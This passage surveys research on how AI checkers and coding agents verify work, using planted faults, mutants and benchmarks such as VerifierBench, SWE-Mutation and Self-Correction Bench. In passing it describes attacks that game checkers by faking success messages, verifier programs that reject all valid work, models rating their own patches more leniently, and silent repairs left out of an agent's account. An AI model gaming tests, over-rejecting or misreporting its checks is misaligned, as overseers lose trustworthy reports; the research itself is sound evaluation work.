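*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether twelve models reviewing hardware designs could explain the defects they flagged. Some of the models also rejected more than half of the correct designs. Two of the twelve compared each explanation with the buggy design, the correct design and the output of a failing simulation, without being told who had written it. A third settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation they had labelled as a false claim. Of 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, 94% cited the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the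 buggy designs and correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

Pairing corrects for much of this without anyone reading the explanations. A model that invents a defect in the mutant will often invent one in the parent too, and the two flags cancel. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 41% of the correct designs, so its paired discrimination was about 0.32, which is much closer than its catch rate to the share of designs it explained correctly. But pairing fails when the edit triggers a mistaken complaint. If someone changes a correct unit to a wrong one, and the checker objects that the number is too large, the pair scores 1 even though the checker has misunderstood the problem.

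Conversely, a model sometimes notices a discrepancy but doesn't count it as a fault. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a model had judged a faulty run safe, and in nine of them the model acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Mohammadi's step checker missed 41 invented promises, and for at least 11 of them it mentioned the invented content in its explanation but accepted it. A clearer instruction might help in these cases more than better evidence would.

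Scoring the reason also changes the false alarm rate. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers that correctly cited the newer standard. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of them, but never claimed that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. Whether those 19 objections are false alarms depends on the purpose of the check. They don't matter when measuring how well the model recognises outdated citations, but a user would still waste time reading them.

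### Matching a complaint to a planted fault

When a checker writes its objections in prose, somebody has to decide whether any of them refers to the planted fault. Suppose the experimenter has deleted the caveat from the bicycle report and recorded the fault as "The report no longer mentions that South's counters were offline in May." One checker writes, "The drop in South may just reflect missing sensor data." Another writes, "The report mentions that South fell in May but gives no cause." Only the first has found the fault, but the second shares more words with the record.

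The simplest methods compare places and words. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, matched reviews to 150 planted errors with a program that gave each complaint points:

- 3 points if it named the same line as the record of the error, or 1 point if it named a line within five lines of it
- up to 4 points for the share of the record's keywords that appeared in the complaint
- 1 point if it gave the same type of error

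Two points were enough for a match, so, as Song acknowledges, a complaint about the right line counted as a catch regardless of its content. A complaint about a nearby line also counted if it gave the right type of error, even if it shared no keywords with the record. Matching by location is also hard for deletions, because the missing text no longer has a line.

Keyword matching can miss a correct complaint written in a different language from the record. Song's documents and records were in Korean, but in one run a checker wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English. Correct complaints in those reviews would have shared few keywords with the Korean records, so the program may have missed some of that checker's catches.

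Sentence similarity handles differences in wording better. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then scores how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction, and counts a match if the score is above some threshold.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three methods of matching concerns raised in reviews of research papers. Word overlap matched 13% of the concerns, sentence similarity 36%, and a language model that could also read the reviewed paper 37%. The last two methods had similar totals but often matched different concerns, and their agreement on individual matches was only 0.39 out of 1. Sentence similarity may therefore be good enough for an overall score, but it is unreliable for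 deciding which faults a checker missed.

Combining the methods is safer. When Nguyen and colleagues required both the right quotation and the right explanation, a program checked the quotation and a judge model checked the explanation. Requiring both prevents a vague complaint about another part of the paper from counting as a catch, but it can also reject a good explanation attached to the wrong quotation.

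### Why longer lists score higher

Many checkers return a list of complaints instead of a single verdict. Each extra complaint is another chance to match the planted fault. If every irrelevant complaint has a 5% chance of matching by accident, independently of the others, a list of five will match 23% of the time and a list of twenty 64% of the time. A longer list can also include doubtful guesses that sometimes turn out to be right. Nguyen and colleagues observe that systems such as OpenAIReview help mainly by letting a model make more comments, about 19 per paper compared with 3.7 from a single prompt.

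Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*. They tested how well language models compare a class diagram with a written description of the same system. A class diagram has a box for each concept, such as a book or a library member, that lists its properties, and lines that show how concepts relate. They started with 50 pairs of diagram and description, 45 by experts and five simpler ones of their own. They then used 11 mutation operators to plant one defect at a time, producing 547 mutants.

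| Planted defect | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Remove a property | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible class that the description doesn't justify | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible property that the description doesn't justify | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a technical class that belongs in the code | 86.6% |
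| Add a technical property that belongs in the code | 92.6% |
| Add a class from an unrelated subject | 95.8% |
| Add a property from an unrelated subject | 97.8% |

Fixed rules made the removals, the reversal and the irrelevant relationships, and a language model helped with the other six operators. As with research papers, the models were worst at noticing omissions.

Delcourt and colleagues tested six configurations, three models with two prompts each. Each configuration listed the problems it found in every mutant. A program counted the planted defect as caught if the similarity between its description and any listed problem reached 0.55. On 209 hand-labelled results, the program found 95% of the true matches, but 14% of the matches it reported were wrong. The researchers had chosen the threshold using the same 209 results, all from one model, so it may work less well on other results.

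Modelling experts also judged all 428 complaints that the six configurations made about ten unmodified diagrams, to see how many were justified.

| Model | Planted defects caught | Complaints about unmodified diagrams that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex look equally good on planted defects alone. But almost two thirds of GPT-5-mini's complaints about the unmodified diagrams were invalid, compared with just over a third of GPT-5.3-Codex's. Delcourt and colleagues explain that a checker that reports many possible problems is more likely to match a planted one, even when most of its complaints are wrong. They didn't vary the number of complaints alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

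The results are more encouraging for the method as a whole. The more detailed prompt did better on both measures, and the two measures ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of configurations in the same order, with a correlation of 0.62. With only six configurations, however, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance almost one time in five. The expert judgments are also uncertain. Two experts labeled each complaint but agreed only 65% of the time, and another person settled the rest.

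Experimenters can limit the advantage of long lists by capping the number of complaints, as Xi and colleagues did, but the right cap depends on how many real problems the artifact has. Running the matching program on the checker's complaints about the parent as well would be more informative. Suppose the planted defect is a missing "Library" class. The parent still has the class, so any complaint about the parent that matches the defect's description must be a mistake by the checker or the matching program. If the program finds a match for 80% of the mutants and 15% of their parents, the paired discrimination is the difference, 0.65. This method requires no expert judgments, and it removes the credit a checker gets just for writing a longer list.

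## Using planted faults to grade the tests that agents write

Agents often check their work by writing and running a test or a small program that returns only a pass or a fail. For example, the agent that wrote the bicycle report might write a script that recounts the trips from the file and fails the report if a figure is wrong. An experimenter can grade the script separately by running it on reports already known to be right or wrong. Because the result is only a pass or a fail, nobody has to match reported errors to planted faults.

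A good script has to reject every report that breaks a requirement and accept every report that meets them all. Doing only one of these is easy, since a script that rejects every report will reject all the bad ones. Accepting every correct report is hard because most tasks allow many correct answers. For example, a script that searches the report for "11,000" would reject a report that gives the same total as "eleven thousand". Planted faults test only whether the script rejects bad reports, so the experimenter also needs correct reports that differ from the original to test whether it accepts good ones.

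Tests can run every line of a program and still miss faults, as in the delivery-charge example. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* reports that some test suites had 100% coverage but a mutation score of only 4%.

### Grading programs on both requirements

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks from existing benchmarks. For each task, the agents received the usual instructions and environment and wrote a program to judge other attempts at it, without having to do the task themselves. In 95 tasks, an attempt consists of calls to software tools. Another 80 involve actions in a simulated environment, such as exchanging an item in a customer's order, and the other 47 are repairs to real software.

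An agent could try its program on attempts it made up, but it never saw the 4,993 attempts the researchers used for grading.

| Kind of attempt | Right verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | 222 |
| Valid variant | Pass | 1,344 |
| Ordinary error | Fail | 2,629 |
| Attack on the checker | Fail | 798 |

The valid variants include 840 that differ from the reference only in presentation and 504 that reach a correct result by another route. Most of the ordinary errors are familiar planted faults, such as a missing step or an altered value. The attacks exploit gaps in the checking, for instance by faking a success message.

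All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid attempts and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. These six models include the highest and lowest on each measure.

| Model | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
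| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Yin and colleagues calculated both percentages for each task, averaged them over all the tasks, and combined them:

normalised score = % of valid attempts accepted + % of invalid attempts rejected − 100.

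This score is close to paired discrimination in percentage points, so a program that rejects everything again scores 0. A missing verdict counts as wrong whatever the right answer was, so a program that always crashed would score −100.

How often the programs accepted valid attempts depended heavily on the kind of task. On average, they accepted 79% of valid attempts at the tool-call tasks, but only 40% at the software repairs and 28% at the tasks in simulated environments. They rejected between 85% and 91% of attacks on all three kinds. A test made only of attacks would have given GPT-5.6-sol's programs a perfect score in the simulated environments, even though they accepted only 23% of the valid attempts there.

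### Programs that reject everything

For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task, valid or not.

Yin and colleagues also had GPT-6-astra write a separate batch of programs under several settings. In one setting, the 222 programs accepted an average of 64.0% of valid attempts and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of them rejected everything. The averages for the other 147 work out at about 97% of valid attempts accepted and 92% of invalid ones rejected. The 64% acceptance rate therefore describes a typical program poorly, since most programs worked well and about a third didn't work at all. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so the averages for the 147 don't show what the model would achieve if it stopped writing programs that reject everything.

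In the same setting, 99 programs rejected at least one valid attempt, and 76 of these rejected every valid attempt. Running each program on a single correct solution would have exposed those 76. But in ordinary use an agent has only its own attempt, and it can't always be sure that attempt is correct. When its program rejects the attempt, the error may be in either one. An agent that always trusts the program could therefore spoil correct work.

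### When an agent's tests share its mistake

Yin and colleagues examined 16 of GPT-6-astra's faulty programs to find out why the agents had missed the errors. They chose programs whose failures they could explain, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is. In eight cases, the agent never saw its program accept a complete solution before finishing. In the other eight, the agent's own tests passed, but they included only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed.

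One of those tasks was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's program rejected any patch (a set of changes to the code) that changed files with certain names, apparently to stop solutions from tampering with the tests. One of those names was `__init__.py`, which many of Django's ordinary source files also have. To test the program, the agent wrote a patch that it considered correct, an incorrect patch and an empty one. The program passed the first and failed the other two, as intended. But the correct patch changed a file called `query.py`, so the trial never triggered the rule about `__init__.py`.

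All four valid patches in the benchmark changed `__init__.py`, and the program rejected them without running them. It also rejected all ten invalid patches, so its catch rate was perfect. The same model, running in different agent software, wrote a program that protected only the test files and judged all 14 patches correctly. That agent had also tried only correct patches to `query.py`, so it succeeded because of a better rule rather than more thorough testing.

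Only a correct patch to a file like `__init__.py` could have revealed the mistake. The program would have rightly rejected an incorrect patch to such a file, so the agent would have had no reason to suspect the rule. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents trace each rule in a checker back to the task's requirements, then vary something the requirements leave open and confirm that the checker still accepts the result. They haven't tested whether this advice helps.

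Having the model reason for longer didn't help much. GPT-6-astra's normalised score rose by 0.5 points with one kind of agent software and fell by 1.3 with another. One possible reason is that agents could run code in the task's environment only 20 times per task, and those that reasoned for longer reached this limit far more often. With one kind of software, they reached it before writing the first version of the program in 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, compared with none when they reasoned less.

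*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026), which shares several researchers with *VerifierBench*, also found that generated programs err mainly by rejecting correct work. To improve the programs, the researchers gave the agent a list of the evidence its program could read, along with nine principles, such as judging the outcome instead of the method. On two benchmarks that they hadn't used to design these aids, agreement with the official verdicts rose from 0.34 to 0.47 on one and from 0.47 to 0.55 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The aids seem to help, but agreement is still too low for an agent to rely on the programs safely.

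### Checking the answer key

These scores are only as good as the labels on the attempts. Yin and colleagues labelled each attempt when they made it, then audited the labels and the original benchmarks' official checkers in six ways:

- They ran the official checker on every attempt and compared its verdict with the label.
- They repeated the runs from the same starting point to see whether the verdicts changed.
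- They linked each verdict to the exact attempt and version of the checker that produced it.
- They looked for attempts that would appear identical to a checker but had opposite labels.
- They confirmed that the attempts would expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
- They mutated the official checker and confirmed that the verdict on at least one attempt changed.

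When a label and an official verdict disagreed, the researchers checked the task's requirements to decide which was right. The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 35 of them because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. The audit also removed five tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the rules for leaving out optional values, and three from a benchmark of software repairs, where a patch that did nothing could pass because of errors in processing the test results.

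Yin and colleagues mutated the official checkers to test whether the attempts were varied enough. Suppose the official checker for a refund task looks up the amount in the database and confirms that the agent informed the customer. The researchers delete the database check and run the altered checker on all the attempts. If no verdict changes, no attempt fails because of that check alone, and a model could write a program that ignores the amount without losing points. The researchers made 1,410 such changes across the 222 remaining tasks, and each one altered at least one verdict.

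However, deleting checks can't reveal a check that was missing from the start. If the benchmark's designers forgot a requirement and Yin and colleagues overlooked it too, the label and the official verdict would agree but both be wrong. The audit is good evidence that the attempts exercise the official checkers, but weaker evidence that those checkers are correct.

### Tests for software repairs

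*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied tests for software repairs on a larger scale. It used 800 real bugs, each with the fix its project adopted. Of these bugs, 500 came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to Python projects, and 300 came from projects in nine other languages. The researchers planted 2,636 faults in the fixes, then asked models to write tests that would detect the original bug and, ideally, the planted faults.

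An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutants. It worked in the files the fix had changed, used a record of which code the benchmark's tests ran, and planted five kinds of error that models often make. Each mutant had to fail at least one test that the correct fix passed, which helps exclude harmless changes. A model then wrote ten test suites for each bug, and the researchers discarded the mutants these suites caught most easily.

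Sun and colleagues report two main rates. The verified reproduction rate is the share of bugs for which the model's tests fail on the original faulty program and pass on the correct fix. The relative detection rate leaves out the mutants that the project's existing tests already catch:

relative detection rate = mutants caught by the model's tests but not by the existing tests ÷ mutants not caught by the existing tests.

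For example, if the existing tests catch one of five mutants and the model's tests catch two of the other four, the rate is 50%. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of seven models in the study, had a verified reproduction rate of 10.20% and a relative detection rate of 36.15%. All seven models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Oddly, the tests met the basic conditions for only one bug in ten but caught 36.15% of the mutants. A likely explanation is that the formula for the detection rate, unlike classical mutation testing, doesn't require the tests to pass on the correct fix, so the 36.15% probably includes many false alarms. Some catches may be legitimate, from suites that passed on the correct fix and caught a mutant without detecting the original bug.

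On average, the models detected 71.04% of the mutants made by conventional methods and 39.81% of the agent-written ones. Sun and colleagues present this drop as a sign that the agent-written mutants are more realistic, but a fault can be hard to catch without resembling a real mistake. Part of the drop also comes from discarding the easiest mutants. The choice of model for writing the mutants hardly mattered, since replacing Claude with DeepSeek or Qwen changed detection rates by at most 1.5 points and left the ranking of the models almost the same.

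### Using mutants to improve the tests

Surviving mutants also show a tester which tests to add. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses two competing agents. One writes tests for a program, the other writes single-line mutants that those tests miss, and the first then improves its tests to catch them. On real bugs in Java projects, this raised the fault detection rate by 8.56% over the best earlier method based on language models.

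During this exchange, both agents treat the current program as correct, which is reasonable when the purpose is to catch bugs that later changes introduce. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined tests written by 11 models and found that mutation scores can indicate how well tests detect real bugs in this situation, where the code can reasonably be assumed bug-free.

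An agent that checks code it has just written can't assume that the code is correct. Suppose it wrote the delivery program with `>` instead of `>=`, so that an order of exactly 50 euros costs 5 euros to ship. If it then derives its tests from the program instead of the requirements, one of them may check for that charge. The test would pass on the faulty program and fail on the mutant that changes `>` to `>=`, which is the correct program. That failure would count as a caught fault and raise the agent's mutation score, even though the test requires the faulty behavior.

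### When a benchmark's own tests are too weak

Benchmarks of coding agents usually use tests to decide whether a solution is correct. In SWE-bench Verified, developers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one. In one task, a program must pass a database password to another program in a form that allows only text. The official fix converts the password to text first, but the test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches from coding agents passed without the conversion.

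Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the benchmark's tests in two stages. In the first, the model wrote additional tests, including some for relevant code that no test had yet run. In the second, it wrote faulty repairs that passed the original tests, then wrote tests to catch those that also passed the tests added in the first stage.

The researchers ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. All 30 agents changed rank. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the runner-up took first place even though its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%.

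The planted faults account for only part of the improvement. GPT-5's initial extra tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Testing more of the relevant code raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the planted faults raised it to 251.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests requiring details specific to the official fix, and corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those 53 tasks would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or 15% of the patches, so the estimate of one in five depends somewhat on the corrections. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

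Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. The best agent had solved only 46% of SWE-bench Pro. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Official tests can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that remained, yet their tests still accepted many wrong patches. Before treating a benchmark's tests as an oracle, an experimenter should try them on planted wrong solutions and on correct solutions that differ from the official one, especially if the same tests will supply the reward for training a model.

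Weak official tests also distort measurements of self-verification, because any faulty solution they accept counts as correct. In Luo and colleagues' study, the official grader accepted 51.5% of the solutions that the agents had passed. If one in five of those accepted solutions were also wrong, only about 41% of the solutions that the agents passed would have been correct. However, that study used a different set of tasks, and its grader may have been better or worse.

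## Checking one's own work compared with checking someone else's

In most of the experiments so far, the checker examined work that somebody else had written or altered. Self-verification is different because the agent is looking for its own mistakes, and a planted fault isn't one of them. Suppose the agent that wrote the bicycle report counted trips by return date when the task asked for the date of hire. If it recounts the trips, it will probably repeat the mistake and get the same totals. But if an experimenter changes one figure in the finished report, the same recount will expose the change. A high catch rate on such changes therefore wouldn't show that the agent catches its own errors.

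An agent may also judge work more leniently when the work appears to be its own. An experimenter can try to reproduce this leniency by making a planted fault look like the agent's own, or can plant nothing and study agents' real mistakes.

### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. An experimenter who controls this text can put a sentence into the model's turn that the model never wrote. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's turn or in the user's message and let the model continue. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in the model's own turn.

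The benchmark has three sets of errors. One contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. Another contains 1,313 school-level word problems, each with a mistake that GPT-4.1 planted in one step of the solution. The last contains 448 harder mathematical solutions with genuine mistakes by language models, though not by the models under test. A model succeeds if it reaches the right final answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

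blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's turn).

On the 448 harder solutions, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 75.4% of the errors when they appeared in the user's turn and 8.3% when they appeared in its own. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.083 ÷ 0.754 = 0.89. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% and 2.0%, which also gives 0.89. But moving the errors from the user's turn to the model's own lowered the correction rate by 67 percentage points for Qwen and 16 for Llama, so the ratio should be reported with both rates.

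The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models corrected identical errors in the user's turn. But the two conditions differ in more than who appears to have made the error. The model responds to an error in the user's message with a fresh reply, whereas to correct one in its own turn, it has to interrupt an answer that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. Neither condition asks the model to check anything, so the blind spot measures unprompted correction.

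Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the word problems, the share of errors corrected rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% corrected when the error was in the user's message. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five collections of ordinary example answers, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait", "But" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning written by models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of them weren't mathematical. Part of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, from 65% to 56% on the word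 problems. The larger part was a real gain, from 2% to 36%, on errors in its own turn. (Fine-tuning on planted errors has a poorer record.)

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. The difference between a model's average internal activity when the error is in the user's turn and when it is in the model's own turn gives a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the user's side while the error was in its own turn raised its correction rate on the word problems from 2% to 26%, while a random push of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

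Models trained to reason before answering had a small or even negative blind spot. Most leading models now work this way, so the 64.5% figure describes an older kind of model.

### Mistakes the models really made

Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B had corrected 65% of the planted mistakes in word problems when they appeared in the user's message, but it corrected 9.9% of its own mistakes from one mathematics benchmark. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems raised that only to 12.4%.

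The headline figure of 64.5% is a share of the errors that a model can correct when they appear to be someone else's, and few of these models' own mistakes were of that kind. Tsui accordingly describes the headline figure as a property of the controlled design, and the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound may be slightly too high, because a model that gets a second try at a problem will sometimes answer correctly without noticing anything wrong with the earlier answer. Asking the question again without the error would show how often this happens.

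Putting a fault in the model's turn may also fail to reproduce the leniency that models show towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and rate each patch's correctness, then ran the official tests. They measured the chance that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was 0.99 when a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did both in one response. It was 0.99 again when another model's patches were placed in the rating model's turn. Telling models who had written a patch made little difference to their ratings.

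An experimenter who tested this checker only on other models' patches would conclude that it was nearly perfect and miss the drop on its own patches. The developer can easily remedy the drop by having the model check its work in a new conversation.

These results look inconsistent with Tsui's, where putting someone else's error in the model's turn was enough to produce a large effect. The difference may be that Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a judgement, while Tsui's models had to stop and reconsider without being asked.

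### Following agents without planting anything

In their study of command-line agents, Luo and colleagues planted no faults and instead graded each agent's first complete solution. The agents almost always checked these solutions, even though the software running them didn't instruct them to verify anything, but they caught only about six in ten of the wrong ones. They missed errors mainly because their checks were inadequate, rather than because they failed to look, which is the problem Tsui measured.

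The study's detection rate depends on some fairly generous definitions. A solution counts as complete once the agent could submit it, even if the agent still regards it as a draft. In the run with the Coq proof, the agent filled in the missing steps, compiled the file, got an error and fixed it. The compilation counts as self-verification, though a programmer might call it ordinary work. An error also counts as detected if a check's output visibly contradicts a requirement, even if the agent overlooks the contradiction.

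Another rule works in the opposite direction by counting only the checks before the agent's first repair, so an error that the agent finds later still counts as missed. The effect is large for strong models. In 100 runs by GPT-5.5, about 49 first solutions were right and 51 were wrong. The first checks exposed about 25 of the 51, and the agent fixed 19 of those. Yet about 79 of the final solutions were right, so the agent must have fixed at least 10 others that the first checks had missed. The finding that only 51.5% of passed solutions were right therefore applies to solutions that passed an early check. On average, 57.3% of the agents' final solutions were right.

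Some of those late fixes may reflect labelling mistakes, because a solution marked complete too early would look like one the agent later repaired. Three language models did the labelling. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, they were right 77% to 87% of the time. All three agreed on the exact point of the first solution in 74% of runs, and a majority vote settled most of the others. The replays were more dependable, with 98% producing a valid grade.

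### Detecting an error and repairing it

Agents fixed only 49.36% of the errors that their checks had exposed. The rates varied widely between models.

| Model | First solutions right | Wrong ones exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
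| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Out of 100 wrong first solutions, Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed about 70 and the agent repaired 16, while GPT-5.5's checks exposed about 50 and the agent repaired 37. A benchmark that counted only exposed errors would rank the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, higher, even though that model leaves more errors unrepaired.

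Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a model's repair rate and its final accuracy. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because each repair adds a correct final solution. A model that writes better code will also tend to fix code better. The study counts errors as detected even if the agent never noticed them, so the repair rate includes those errors too. An agent can therefore fail to repair an error because it misread the output of its own check or because it understood the problem and couldn't solve it, and these failures call for different remedies.

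A model that correctly objects to an answer may still replace it with another wrong one if it has no tool to check the replacement. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined models that revised their own answers or debated with other models. When a model objected to wrong content, its replacement was also wrong more than half the time in every group of runs with enough cases to judge. The objection would still be useful if the agent reported the problem to the user instead of guessing again.

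A model can also repair an error without mentioning it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check it. Other versions added an identical copy of the claim, presented as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, with the best version adding 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from never rejecting the arithmetic errors to rejecting 87% of them when the copy was presented as a memory. In a separate check on another model, adding a second copy inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the gain didn't come just from drawing attention to the error.

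But the share of correct final answers didn't change significantly. The models often recalculated the value correctly and continued without naming the mistake. With only 30 tasks per combination, changes of up to 17 points weren't significant, so the researchers may have missed a modest improvement. They also kept only tasks on which the model had let the error stand before they asked for an audit.

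These silent repairs would be scored as misses if an experimenter counted explicit objections, but as successes under Tsui's measure, which scores the final answer. A silent repair is acceptable to someone who needs only the answer, but not to someone who relies on the agent's account of its checks, because the wrong value may still be in the log or in an earlier section of the report. Experimenters should record objections and repairs separately.

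A model's ability may affect detection and repair differently. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors were deeper. The falling detection rates in the table fit this idea, but the repair rates rise. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues' agents could test their repairs by running them, while the models in the other study had no outside feedback.

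### When another model does the checking

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a different model may catch more of them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems, using the models' natural errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote a program for every problem. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs without running them and returned each program either unchanged or corrected.

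| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

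GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own wrong drafts, a far higher share than Tsui's small models fixed of their own errors. It saw each draft in a new prompt, presented as a submitted solution, so it had no sign that the work was its own. It may also have solved some problems from scratch without finding the bug in the draft. Because it returned only a program, we can't tell which fixes came from finding the bug.

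The same reviewer, a second model, made Claude's work worse than it was without review. It fixed 3 wrong programs but broke 13 correct ones by acting on false alarms. Because 106 drafts were correct and only 10 were wrong, even a fairly low rate of false alarms outweighed the repairs.

Song used planted errors to test whether different models miss different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song compared ten kinds of review in 900 sessions. Claude reviewed the work either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed it. Song scored the reviews with F1, which rewards catching planted errors and penalizes reporting errors that don't match any of them.

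Most of the comparisons found no clear difference. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, Claude in a new conversation 28.6%, and Claude in the original conversation 27.1%. Neither GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in a new conversation nor Claude's gain from starting one was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, scored 24.0%. Failing to find a difference among 30 artifacts doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Claude didn't see the original request in the new conversation, so that comparison changed two things at once. Claude had also planted the errors in separate sessions, so even in the original conversation it wasn't checking a mistake it had made while writing.

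One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%), a significant difference. But on the 145 errors available for the other comparison, the mixed pair caught 82 and two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mixed pair may have done better than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because mixing models helps.

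The counts also suggest that the two models tend to miss some of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude caught 56 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the 150, but both missed 65. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer, and the matching program may have overlooked correct complaints from both.

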